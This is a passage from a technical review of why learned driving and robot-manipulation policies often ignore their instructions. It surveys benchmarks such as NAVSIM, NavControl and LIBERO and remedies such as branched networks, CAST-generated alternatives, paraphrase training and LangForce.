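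The tiny effect of the goal, together with the failed missions, is good evidence that the policy hardly used the goal. The tiny effect isn't conclusive on its own, because an expert who flies smoothly would probably also change velocity only slightly in the first instant after getting a new goal.

Removing the last command from the policy's inputs didn't solve the problem, because the policy copied its measured velocity instead. After three rounds of DAgger, a version with neither input did respond to the goal, which now changed its output by 0.42 metres per second, but it predicted the expert poorly and completed only about 13% of missions. The best DAgger policy, which still had both inputs, completed 21%. The policy needs information about the drone's motion to fly well, much as the robot arm's policy needs to see the drawer.

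A driving benchmark in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) resembles a direct test of this overlap, but its result for an imitation-trained planner can't show that the planner ignored an instruction. The benchmark kept the first second of real traffic recordings and gave the car new destinations, such as one that required a turn where the human driver had gone straight. The planner reached 51.0% of the original destinations and 20.6% of those in the new set. However, as the paper describes the planner, its inputs are past movements and the map, so it never received the destination.

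Their other results are more useful. The planner proposes six paths, and always choosing the one that ended nearest the destination raised completion only to 30.8%. The six paths therefore often didn't include a usable route, although some of the new destinations may have been harder to reach. Adding reinforcement learning, with the destination as an input, raised completion to 49.6%, but it also increased the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 8.9% to 26.8%.

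### Failure at the first step

A copycat policy goes wrong because its own actions feed back into its observations. A policy can ignore its instruction without any such feedback. The robot in the kitchen can head for the drawer on its first movement, before it has any previous action to copy. Its inputs differ from those in training because the person asked for the stove, not because of anything the robot did.

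A developer is likely to notice a copycat policy sooner than one that ignores its instruction. A copycat policy has a low validation loss, but it often fails as soon as it controls the car or the drone. A policy that ignores its instruction can still succeed when it controls the robot, as OpenVLA-OFT did on LIBERO Object.

Remedies for copying the previous action don't automatically help either. Hiding that action doesn't stop the policy from seeing the kitchen. With DAgger, the expert labels the states that the policy reaches, but if every session in that kitchen starts with a request for the drawer, the expert will keep confirming that the drawer is right.

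## Why do driving policies miss turns they are told to take?

Some driving policies miss turns because they hardly use the command. In their training data, the road and the car's recent motion usually showed which way the driver was going. Others use the command and start the turn, but then run off the road. It is hard to distinguish these failures using the usual driving scores, some of which barely change when a policy misses a turn.

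### A branch for each command

Codevilla and colleagues called their method conditional imitation learning. A human driver pressed a button on approaching each junction to record the plan: turn left, turn right or go straight on. A fourth command, "continue", covered ordinary driving along a road. The network learned by behaviour cloning, with this loss for each example:

(s − ŝ)² + λ (g − ĝ)²

Here s and g are the driver's steering and acceleration, ŝ and ĝ are the network's predictions, and λ sets how much acceleration counts.

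They tried two designs. In the simpler one, the command is one more input next to the image and the car's speed. They warned that here "the network is not forced to take the commands into account". The alternative, the branched design, uses the command as a switch:

action = A_l( J(o) )

J is a set of layers that all commands share, and A_l is a separate output network, or branch, for command l. Only left-turn examples train the left-turn branch, so the network can't learn one average response to all commands.

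| | Command as an input | One branch per command |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trips completed, training town | 78% | 88% |
| Simulated trips completed, new town | 52% | 64% |
| Turns missed by a model truck | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kilometres between driving errors, training town | 3.97 | 2.34 |

Each simulated result covers 50 trips, so the branched network's lead is only five or six trips per town. But it also did better with the truck, a one-fifth-scale vehicle on a course with 14 junctions. The branched network reached its destination more often, though the simpler design drove further between errors. Even the simpler design clearly used its commands, because a network given no commands completed only 20% of trips in the training town.

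Both designs trained on batches with equal numbers of examples for each command. Without this balancing, ordinary road-following would have dominated the batches. The driver also spent two hours in one small town, so he or she presumably passed the same junctions with different commands.

Branching needs a short, fixed list of commands, each with enough examples to train its own branch. A request such as "take the second left after the bridge" has no branch. The copycat problem can also still arise within each branch.

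### The same junction under every command

Much recent work uses NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. The planner gets one recorded moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds. NAVSIM then simulates the car following that path while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. Each moment comes with one command, which matches what the human driver did.

In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) extended NAVSIM with a dataset called NavControl. They selected 14,918 moments just before a junction and used the map to find every direction the car could take. They kept 1,512 of these moments for testing, with a total of 3,531 commands.

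Their Navigation Compliance metric, NAVI, is 1 if the planned path ends on a lane of the commanded route and 0 otherwise. The Controllability Measure combines it with NAVSIM's driving score:

Controllability Measure = average over feasible commands of (NAVI × driving score)

A safe path down the wrong road therefore gets no credit. But NAVI is a fairly lenient test. If the commanded route includes the road leading up to the junction, a plan that stops before the junction passes no matter which command was given.

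Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores thousands of candidate paths and picks the best, ended on the commanded route in 69.6% of cases. The test covered every feasible command, including the original one, so the failure rate for alternative commands alone is probably higher than the 30% that Wu and colleagues' abstract reports for them. If Hydra-MDP followed all 1,512 original commands, it failed on about 53% of the 2,019 alternatives. A planner that ignored commands and always took the recorded route would score about 43% overall, assuming that no path counted for two routes. So Hydra-MDP responds to commands, but far less reliably than the 69.6% overall score suggests.

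Wu and colleagues propose two causes. One is that the training data pair each scene with a single command, so they don't show how the right path changes with the command. The other is that the scores used to train such planners don't penalise wrong turns clearly enough. The closest thing to a navigation score is progress, which measures how far along the human driver's route the path ends. A path that leaves the route can still get partial credit, because its endpoint is matched to the nearest point on the route.

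To address the first cause, they added NavControl's training scenes to four planners' training data. To address the second, they built NaviHydra, a version of Hydra-MDP that also learns to predict NAVI for each candidate path.

| Planner | On commanded route, before and after adding data | Driving score, before and after | Controllability Measure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8%, 70.2% | 68.8, 61.8 | 49.9, 48.6 |
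| Transfuser | 67.5%, 81.5% | 83.4, 72.6 | 59.4, 62.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6%, 74.8% | 91.4, 88.3 | 63.8, 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9%, 87.6% | 91.4, 88.0 | 67.6, 77.5 |

After the extra training, all four planners followed more commands but drove worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of turning. The test scenes hadn't changed, so a likely reason is that the planners now attempted turns they had previously avoided. The added examples may also have made their driving worse. No human had driven the alternative routes, so the planners that learn by imitation had to copy the best-scoring of 4,096 candidate paths. Transfuser's comfort score fell from 99.8 to 89.9.

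Removing NAVI from NaviHydra's training lowered its compliance on NavControl from 87.6% to 64.8%. The full version in this comparison had trained on the added junctions, and the other presumably had too. If so, the data alone didn't make this planner follow commands. The two versions scored 98.0% and 97.8% on NAVSIM's ordinary test, where every command matches the recording, so a developer using only that test would have seen almost no difference. Both versions also had a laser scanner for that test.

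### A stricter test of 23 models

*PlanContext* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) also changes the command while keeping the scene fixed, but has much stricter criteria for success. The planner must take the original route under the original command and the new route under the new one. The whole car must also stay within the permitted road, and the new path must pass checks for collisions, traffic lights and comfort.

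When the new route was less than two seconds away, the 23 models tested succeeded 10% of the time on average, and the best succeeded 22.5% of the time. A car that turned correctly but clipped the edge of the road would also fail, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the command.

The average for changing lanes was 0.45%. Some of that may come from the test itself, because the car has to reach the next lane within four seconds and NAVSIM uses the same "left" command for a turn and a lane change.

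The benchmark also includes commands that the car should not carry out yet, or at all, such as a turn it has already passed. A planner that ignores commands does well on these. DynVLA scored 64.5% on them and 0% on the turns it should have taken. StateMLP, a small network that plans without camera images, had the opposite problem. It made 15.6% of the required turns, more than most of the models, but correctly handled only 8.7% of the cases where it should have kept to its route.

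Li, Gao and colleagues report that models with better driving scores tended to respond to commands worse, with a rank correlation of −0.54. Their table suggests that the models fall into two groups. Eight models had almost the same driving score on the selected scenes as on the full NAVSIM test, and none made more than 1.8% of the required turns. The other fifteen scored 7 to 12 points lower on the selected scenes, and each made more of the required turns than any of the eight. Among those fifteen, models with better driving scores tended to respond to commands better, with a rank correlation of about +0.5.

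If the selected scenes were simply harder, all 23 models should have lost points. Some may have lost points because the benchmark's original commands differ somewhat from those they trained on, which would hurt only models that use commands. The eight may have learned to ignore commands, or the commands may not have reached them properly during testing, a possibility worth checking given the *LIBERO-PRO* fault. Either way, the overall correlation is weak evidence that learning to drive well makes a model worse at following commands.

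### Why the score barely notices

A planner can score about as well on NAVSIM with missing or wrong commands as with correct ones. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Transfuser missing, random or constant commands. It scored between 84.2 and 84.7, compared with 84.0 with the correct commands. They conclude that current systems don't truly understand or use navigation information.

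That conclusion is too strong. It isn't clear whether Transfuser was retrained for each condition, and if so, the scores show only that it didn't need the command. In one of the paper's examples, the released model did respond to a command. When told to turn right at a roundabout, it planned a path against the traffic. It also scored 67.5% on NavControl, well above the 43% expected from a planner that always takes the recorded route.

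*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) helps explain why the score changes so little. In about half of NAVSIM's turning examples, the car is already turning at the start, and every policy tested continued the turn in at least 99% of these. When the turn has not begun, a plan to go straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds, so it scores almost as well as a plan to turn.

A planner called garage normally receives points along its route. A version trained without those points scored less than half a point lower on NAVSIM. But in three simulators where the policy had to drive through the junction itself, its pass rate on turns was 7, 19 and 29 percentage points lower.

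### Better directions

Driving policies may miss turns partly because their training data contains misleading commands. Hua and colleagues point out that datasets often infer the command from where the human driver went next. A car going straight on at a roundabout can get the label "turn left" because it swings to the left. A driver who changes lanes to prepare for a distant turn may get the label "go forward". Such labels make the command a less reliable guide to the driver's action, so a network is less likely to learn to follow it.

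Their alternative combines points along the planned route with the kind of text a navigation app provides, such as the next manoeuvre and the distance to it. Their own model scored 85.9 on NAVSIM without any directions, 86.1 with an ordinary command and 88.2 with four route points and the text. Most of the improvement came from the route points, since the model scored 87.7 with them alone.

These gains show that the model uses the added information, but not that it follows instructions better. Route points follow the centre of the road, so they also help a car stay on it. Hua and colleagues calculated the time estimate in the text from the recorded future path, so it may reveal something about how the human drove. A test with alternative routes would better show whether the model follows instructions.

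More precise directions don't help if the network can't translate them into driving actions. Codevilla and colleagues also gave a network an arrow that always pointed to its destination. The network completed only 24% of trips in the training town and tended to leave the road to take shortcuts.

### Turning without a human in the loop

NAVSIM is an open-loop test, in which the policy's errors never affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives and has to deal with the results. Gao and colleagues collected 269 ordinary left and right turns from three closed-loop simulators, which reconstruct real streets from recordings. The six released policies they tested passed 36% of the turns on average. Four of the six had comparable scores on NAVSIM's turning examples, where they succeeded 86% to 95% of the time.

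Only a minority of these failures came from ignoring the command. In HUGSIM, the simulator where the researchers started each turn from eight slightly different positions, going straight on or turning the wrong way accounts for about a fifth of the failures, calculated from the published figures, and leaving the road accounts for nearly half.

Small steering errors caused many of the failures, even though the policies were following the instruction to turn. Rotating the car by 4° as it entered the junction made three policies fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the rotation was towards one side. Correcting the plans for the car's heading error, usually by less than 2°, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed three.

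Gao and colleagues retrained part of an open-source lane-keeping model that had passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on human driving raised this to 51%, and a further stage, which included corrections for situations caused by the policy's own driving, raised it to 76%.

WA-JEPA is a clearer case of a policy that ignores its command. It passed 68% of turns in HUGSIM, the most of any model tested, but most of its failures after reaching the junction were missed turns. At T-junctions, changing its command from left to right moved the end of its planned path by less than 1°, compared with about 80° for two other models.

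Gao and colleagues argue that driving policies miss these turns because "the training data never required the command". In 78% of the turns in WA-JEPA's training data, the car's past motion already showed the turn, and the images revealed most of the rest. When the researchers set the command to "straight" in 300 recorded turns, WA-JEPA still planned the turn in 279 of them. It reached the correct exit 86% of the time at junctions with only one possible exit, compared with 65% at junctions with more than one. In DrivoR, another planner, the command determined the path only at low speed, when the car's motion is a weaker indication of where it is going.

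Closed-loop tests can also hide a policy's bad steering. *Bench2Drive*, a popular benchmark in the CARLA simulator, has a controller that can replace the model's steering with steering towards the route. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that in some scenarios the controller did this in more than half of all frames. Without these replacements, the model UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and UniAD completed no routes successfully. VAD, a similar model, scored about the same as before.

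### Lane changes that never happened

In *SafeDriveVLA*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies follow a series of instructions while driving in CARLA. They removed all other traffic and set every light to green, so there was no reason to refuse an instruction. SimLingo, a driving VLA that accepts ordinary sentences, completed none of the lane changes in this closed-loop test, although it had completed 83% in its developers' open-loop test.

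| Policy and type of instruction | Left turns | Right turns | Straight on | Left lane changes | Right lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, fixed command | 100.0% | 92.2% | 84.7% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| SimLingo, sentence | 83.6% | 80.4% | 45.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SafeDriveVLA, fixed command | 89.1% | 90.2% | 80.0% | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| SafeDriveVLA, sentence | 92.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% | 63.6% | 72.4% |

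Unfamiliar wording can't be the main reason for SimLingo's failure, since it also missed most lane changes when given fixed commands. The scoring lowers its results somewhat, because after a car fails one instruction, all later instructions on that route also count as failures. But other policies completed most of the lane changes under the same rule.

The training data may partly explain this. The demonstrations came from an automatic expert driver in ordinary traffic. Xie and colleagues used simple rules to label whether the expert carried out its command, followed it cautiously or overrode it. In 78 of 102 sampled moments with a lane-change command, the expert overrode it. A policy trained to imitate this expert will often be given the command without the lane change. This might also explain why their basic model followed fewer instructions when trained on five times as much data (55.1%,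 down from 65.3%), but was safer when the instructions were dangerous.

SafeDriveVLA is designed to separate the decision to follow an instruction from the driving itself. It uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, to simulate what would happen if the car did exactly as asked. It then selects whether to follow the instruction, follow it cautiously or override it, and plans the car's movements accordingly. Adding the explicit decision to the basic model raised the share of instructions followed from 55.1% to 59.8%, and adding the world model raised it to 83.0%.

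The system chooses which movement to imagine by searching the sentence for known phrases and picking one of six standard manoeuvres. It therefore depends on a short list of commands, as the branched network does, even though users can type whole sentences. The test drew its sentences from a fixed set of paraphrases, so it can't show how well the system would handle a request outside that set.

Obeying more often would not in itself make a policy a better driver. Xie and colleagues also gave policies unsafe instructions at dangerous moments, such as to speed up while a pedestrian was crossing. Setting SimLingo to prioritise instructions raised the share it followed in the traffic-free test by only about three percentage points, but its collisions over the 150 dangerous routes rose from 66 to 166, compared with 38 for SafeDriveVLA.

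## Which changes to the training data make robot policies follow instructions?

Training data encourages a policy to use its instruction when people do different things in the same scene, depending on what they were asked to do. Developers therefore want to raise H(l | o), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. In the blue kitchen, people only use the drawer, and in the white one, they only use the stove. The table compares four possible datasets from these kitchens.

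| Dataset | Blue, drawer | Blue, stove | White, drawer | White, stove | H(l \| o), bits | Demonstrations that the kitchen alone predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Ten times as many | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| A few crossed pairings | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.44 | 91% |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50% |

Recording ten times as many demonstrations of the original kitchen-task pairings doesn't help, because a policy can still infer the task from the kitchen every time. With just 20 added demonstrations of the missing pairings, a policy that always does the kitchen's usual task gets 9% of the demonstrations wrong. The balanced dataset is no larger than the original, but a policy that looks only at the kitchen can only guess the task.

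The demonstrated actions have to change with the instructions. If someone asked for the stove in the blue kitchen and the demonstrator still used the drawer, H(l | o) would go up, but the instruction would not help the policy predict the action.

### Large datasets with little overlap

A very large dataset can have the same fault as the two kitchens. Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million robot episodes from many separately collected sub-datasets. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined 27 of them. The images within each one varied far less than those in ordinary vision datasets, and the sub-datasets hardly overlapped, a problem they call fragmentation. The background or camera angle can therefore indicate to a policy which sub-dataset a scene resembles, and so which tasks are likely. In a simulator, three policies trained on this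 data were told to put a spoon on a towel but went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

Xing and colleagues analyse the simplest case, two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Within each one, every task appears equally often from every viewpoint. If u is the task and v is the viewpoint, then

2 I(u; v) / ( H(u) + H(v) ) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of task and viewpoint within the two sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the ratio is 1. With four of each, C is 8 and the ratio falls to 1/3. They conclude that diversity weakens the misleading correlation.

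Both kinds of diversity lower the ratio only by increasing the total entropy. In both cases, the viewpoint still reveals exactly one bit about the task, namely which sub-dataset it belongs to. Adding tasks to a sub-dataset raises H(u | v), so the instruction provides more information beyond what the viewpoint gives, but adding viewpoints leaves H(u | v) unchanged. To reduce the one bit, the sub-datasets have to share tasks or viewpoints.

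Varying the camera viewpoint has helped in practice. In tests on LIBERO Spatial, Xing and colleagues trained policies on two groups of tasks, each with its own range of camera angles, then tested them with the ranges swapped. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together raised success from zero for all three policies, perhaps because the angle became a less useful cue. But when they gave each of ten tasks its own viewpoint, instead of using two viewpoints for all ten, the success of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

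They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two objects, each filmed by a different camera, and tested it with the cameras swapped.

| Training data | Degree of shortcut use, scored by people | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two objects, plus generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

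The result with the third object is more surprising, because the first two objects still never appeared in front of the other camera. The policy could have fitted the new data by using the instruction only to recognise requests for the third object and relying on the camera for the rest. It didn't, which suggests that developers may not have to record every combination. But the experiment was small, and a kitchen with dozens of tasks may need far more overlap.

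Adding generated images to the training data works when the visual cue that the policy follows instead of the instruction has no bearing on the movement. For example, software can redraw a recording from another camera angle and keep the same actions, but it can't turn a recording of someone using the drawer into one of someone using the stove, because that requires different movements.

### Adding the missing tasks

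Hou and Zhao added 59 tasks to LIBERO's existing scenes without moving anything on the table. Each task changes the meaning of the original instruction in one of four ways. They tested π0.5 on all 59, then fine-tuned it on LIBERO's 40 official tasks and either 5 or 16 of the new ones.

| What changes | Example | Tasks | π0.5 before | With 5 new tasks | With 16 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
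| Object | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% | 28.4% | 27.5% |
| Destination | The stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Which of two identical objects | The bowl beside the plate, not the one beside the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| Action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| All new tasks | | 59 | 21.4% | 22.8% | 20.4% |

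The extra data barely changed the overall score, and success on the official tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% with five new tasks and to 85.5% with 16. Comparing smaller training sets shows where the gain disappears. In these comparisons, Hou and Zhao tested each policy only on new tasks it had trained on.

| New tasks in training | Official tasks in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
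| 1 | 0 | 3.75% | 90.0% |
| 5, all from Spatial | 1 | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| The same 5 | 40 | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 16, from three suites | 0 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| The same 16 | 40 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% result shows that π0.5 could learn the movement, but not that it followed the instruction, because it had only one task to learn. Hou and Zhao attribute the decline to a limited capacity to learn many instructions, but their results don't establish this. All the runs with several tasks had the same number of training steps, so each new task got less training as more were added. A policy that completes only 6.2% of the tasks it has just trained on may also have learned little from the scripted demonstrations.

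Other models have done much better on these tasks. Ji and colleagues raised InternW0-Δ's success rate from 37.5% to 71.4% and OpenWAM's from 19.9% to 60.7% by marking the requested object in existing images. On the 13 changed destinations, OpenWAM gained 57.7 points. These results show that current policies can learn the tasks, but they don't explain π0.5's failure, because the method changes the training loss as well as the data.

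### Using the instruction as a label

Training a policy on data that makes the instruction necessary doesn't guarantee that the policy will understand it. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated dataset in which most scenes support 16 tasks. The scene leaves an average of 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits for the four LIBERO suites. They scored each policy on whether it attempted the right behaviour, even if it then dropped the object.

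π0.5 scored 100% on its 16 training tasks in the scene that tests colours, sizes, shapes and actions. The scene was the same for every task, so the policy had to use the instruction to tell them apart. It scored 77.5% when the objects' positions were swapped, and 32.4% when the objects were in their usual places but the instruction combined familiar words in a new way. The policy had apparently learned to use many instructions as labels for trained tasks, without learning what each word contributed.

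Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 for each of these tasks raised the score on new combinations only from 33.5% to 37.8%. The training data may instead need more combinations of words and layouts, which Guo and colleagues suggest but haven't tested.

Varying the layout while keeping the instruction fixed addresses the opposite shortcut, in which a policy selects a movement from the instruction alone, regardless of where the object is. Chen and colleagues therefore pair each instruction with mirrored scenes that require different movements. A full set of kitchen data would need several instructions for each layout and several layouts for each instruction.

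Physical Intelligence, which develops the π policies, ran the most ambitious test of varied data. In its training data, robots clearing tables put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, asked policies to do the reverse, and π0.7 did far better than earlier π models. But π0.7 also learned from more detailed instructions, labels for the quality of each recording and images of the intended result, so varied tasks can't explain all of the improvement. In another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, generated images of the intended result were critical to its success.

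In a more controlled test of the effect of variety, removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks lowered success on new, short tasks substantially more than removing a random fifth did. This supports collecting varied tasks, although the test measured whether the robot could do something new, not whether it would follow an instruction that conflicted with a habitual behavior.

### CAST, or inventing the alternatives

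Recording crossed demonstrations takes a lot of work, because someone has to restore each scene and carry out every alternative. For public datasets it may be impossible, since, as Ji and colleagues point out, the original environment may not be available. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, instead generate alternatives from existing recordings. For a wheeled robot, the method works as follows:

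1. Cut each recording at the points where the robot's direction changes sharply, and label the pieces with simple commands such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. Train a small network, the atomic policy, to carry out these commands using the camera image.
3. At each cut, show the image to a vision-language model and ask what else the robot could have done there. If it turned right into a hallway, for instance, it might have turned left towards a door. The model writes the new instruction and picks the simple command that would begin it.
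4. Use the atomic policy to generate the next eight steps of movement for that command.
5. Train a VLA on the original recordings and the invented alternatives.

The navigation recordings had no instructions, so the vision-language model also wrote descriptions of what the robot had done. The method would be circular if it required a policy that could already go to "the door on the left", so it uses simple commands such as "turn left". These are much easier to learn because their labels come directly from the robot's movement.

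Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on how much the instruction tells about the action. If c is the simple command, then

I(a; l | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | l, o)

The bound holds because c depends only on the action. Inventing several alternative commands for one image raises the first term, and making each instruction imply a single command keeps the second small. If an image is paired equally often with left, right and straight on, and the instruction always specifies which, the instruction provides at least log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information about the action. The bound describes the data and doesn't guarantee that a network will use this information.

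They created 86,000 alternatives for about 16,000 recordings and tested the resulting policy on 27 instructions in an office, a kitchen area and a park. Some instructions were to reach a particular object, and others were to pass on one side of something or move along a wall. The totals below come from the published results for each instruction, which was tested five times.

| Policy | All 27 instructions | The 18 indoor ones |
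|---|---|---|
| VLA trained with CAST | 68 of 135 (50%) | 51 of 90 (57%) |
| Same VLA without the alternatives | 23 of 135 (17%) | 19 of 90 (21%) |
| Smaller network trained with CAST | 44 of 135 (33%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Vision-language model that picks simple commands as the robot drives | 26 of 135 (19%) | 12 of 90 (13%) |
| CoNVOI, a planner that also uses a laser scanner | Not fully tested | 38 of 90 (42%) |

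The first two policies differ only in whether they were trained on the invented alternatives, so the gap between them is good evidence for the method. By these counts, the gap is 33 points, more than the 27 reported in the paper's text. But when the robot had to pass to the left or right of a pillar, the VLA trained with CAST succeeded in only two of ten trials, while the one trained without alternatives succeeded in all ten.

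The evidence for robot arms is weaker. Glossop and colleagues generated about 500,000 alternatives for an existing set of 60,000 recordings, then tested six tasks, ten times each. With only the relevant objects on the table, the VLA trained with CAST succeeded 35 times and the ordinary one 32 times. With other objects added, so that the scene no longer revealed the task, the per-task results add up to 32 successes for CAST and 19 for the ordinary VLA, although the paper gives CAST's total as 35. A larger gap in the second test is what one would expect if CAST made the policy rely more on its instruction. But eight of the 13 extra successes came from one task, putting a mushroom in a pot. On the other five tasks, the VLA trained with CAST succeeded 24 times and the ordinary one 19 times.

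### How good do invented labels have to be?

Eleven people checked a sample of 440 navigation labels. They judged about 60% of the descriptions of real movements and 70% of the invented alternatives to be correct. Most errors were about how the movement related to the surroundings, and some invented movements would probably have caused a collision.

CAST helped despite these errors, but the kind of error matters. If an instruction chooses between left and right and 30% of the labels name the wrong side, the instruction provides only 0.12 bits of information about the direction instead of one. A label that correctly says "left" but is paired with a path too close to a wall does much less damage to instruction following, although it may make the robot a worse driver. Similarly, the driving planners trained on NavControl's extra routes followed more commands but drove worse.

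The invented movements also lack images of what the robot would have seen next, so the policy learns how to start towards the door but gets no examples of continuing from there. This may be one reason it often failed to return to its task after avoiding a person. In one set of tests, people walking in front of the robot lowered its success rate from 63% to 37% in the morning and from 63% to 43% at night.

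Hand-made demonstrations avoid these problems, but the work they require grows with the number of scenes multiplied by the number of tasks in each. Marking the requested object in an existing image takes less work than either approach because nobody has to produce a movement. However, it can only redirect skills the policy already has.

### Training on paraphrases

Rewording the instructions takes even less work. Li and colleagues fine-tuned base OpenVLA on the LIBERO Spatial demonstrations but replaced the ten original instructions with 210 paraphrases. A control policy received the same amount of extra training with the original instructions.

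| Policy | Original wording | Paraphrase | Effect of a paraphrase, in points | Paraphrase in an untrained style | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | −38.0 | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | +2.0 | 83.6% | 2.8% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | −32.0 | 56.4% | Not reported |

The control rules out extra practice as the explanation. The improvement also carried over to polite phrasings that the policy hadn't seen in training, and a second training run gave similar results. The training took about an hour. It slightly lowered success with the original wording, as did the control's training.

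The policy became immune to rewording but still followed its instruction. Its success under a wrong instruction stayed near zero, so its instruction reliance was still 97%. On Goal, the same training reduced the loss caused by paraphrasing from 36.8 points to 4.0.

Adding paraphrases fixed OpenVLA's brittleness because the policy already used its instruction and only had to learn that different sentences can mean the same thing. Paraphrases alone wouldn't fix a policy that ignores its instruction, because they add no new requests. If l is the exact wording, 21 equally common phrasings of "put the bowl in the drawer" add log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, to H(l | o), but I(a; l | o) stays at zero if demonstrators in that kitchen only ever put the bowl in the drawer. A developer who wants to raise H(l | o) therefore has to count distinct requests rather than phrasings.

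*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model to write richer paraphrases of a recording's instruction, based on both the instruction and the recording's first image. The paraphrases can mention positions and visible features, which may help a policy connect words with objects.

Faulty paraphrases could even encourage a policy to ignore its instruction. About a third of Li and colleagues' test paraphrases appeared to change the task, and some of those were also in the training set. When a paraphrase changes the task but the recorded action stays the same, the policy is trained to ignore the change. Base OpenVLA continued to rely on its instruction despite these paraphrases, perhaps because it relied on it so heavily to begin with.

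OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO Object would be a harder case, because it hardly uses its instruction there. Paraphrasing the training instructions would still leave each arrangement of groceries paired with the same item. Adding demonstrations of fetching a different item from the same arrangement would break that pairing.

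## Which changes to the architecture or the training loss help?

A new loss term can affect which of several equally good rules a policy learns, but it can't add information to a dataset. In the simulated task with two mats, for example, training could favour the instruction by making the background harder to use. But no loss term would teach a robot to reach the stove if its training had included no similar movement.

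### LangForce

Lian and colleagues developed LangForce for datasets in which the scene predicts the instruction. It gives the policy's vision-language model 64 query tokens, which are extra input positions with learned contents instead of words. The network that produces the movements receives only the model's internal states at these positions, so the instruction can affect the movements only through them.

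The vision-language model processes its input in order, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Moving the queries therefore hides or reveals the instruction:

| Order of the input | What the queries can draw on | What the predicted movement estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Image, queries, instruction | Image only | p(a \| o) |
| Image, instruction, queries | Image and instruction | p(a \| o, l) |

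Training runs both branches on the same model. The robot uses only the branch with the instruction before the queries, so the other branch adds no delay.

The aim is to increase the log-likelihood ratio between the branches, which Bayes' rule lets us write in two ways:

log p(a | o, l) − log p(a | o) = log p(l | a, o) − log p(l | o)

The ratio is large when the action would have been unlikely without the instruction. Its average over a dataset is I(a; l | o), which depends only on the recordings, so no training method can raise it.

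LangForce uses the right-hand side, because a language model can estimate the probability of a text directly. Its ratio term is

R = log p(l | o, q) − sg[ log p(l | o) ]

where q is the state of the queries in the image-only branch. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the bracketed part as a constant. Otherwise the model could increase R by getting worse at predicting instructions from images. The full loss is

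0.7 × action loss with the instruction + 0.3 × action loss without it − 0.1 × R

A further stop-gradient keeps the action loss without the instruction from changing the vision-language model, so only the movement network learns from it.

As written, R doesn't measure the quantity in the derivation. The queries in q depend only on the image, so they add no information about the recorded action or the instruction beyond what the image contains. R would therefore always be zero for an ideal predictor. Since the subtracted part is treated as a constant, increasing R just trains the model to predict the instruction from the image through the queries. That may still help, because it could push the features that guide the movement to represent objects and tasks, but this explanation differs from the one Lian and colleagues give.

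### What LangForce improved

In SimplerEnv, LangForce completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 55.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Most of the gain came from two of the four tasks, putting an eggplant in a basket (79.2%, up from 54.2%) and a carrot on a plate (63.8%, up from 50.0%). Lian and colleagues also tested partial versions:

| Version | Average success in SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
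| Ordinary training | 55.2% |
| With an added loss for predicting the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| With 64 query tokens, one branch | 57.5% |
| Two branches, no ratio term | 61.3% |
| Two branches and ratio term, no action loss for the image-only branch | 63.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

A little over half of the improvement came before the ratio term was added. Tripling that term's weight brought success back down to 61.6%. Neighbouring rows differ so little that repeated training runs might reorder some of them, but the overall gain is larger.

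These are completion rates, so they don't show how much of the gain came from following instructions. The tests on a real arm are more informative because the robot had to choose among several objects. Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations each for green, blue and yellow blocks, then asked the robot for a red one. LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, its baseline in 2 and π0.5 in 7. With four kinds of vegetable, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71.

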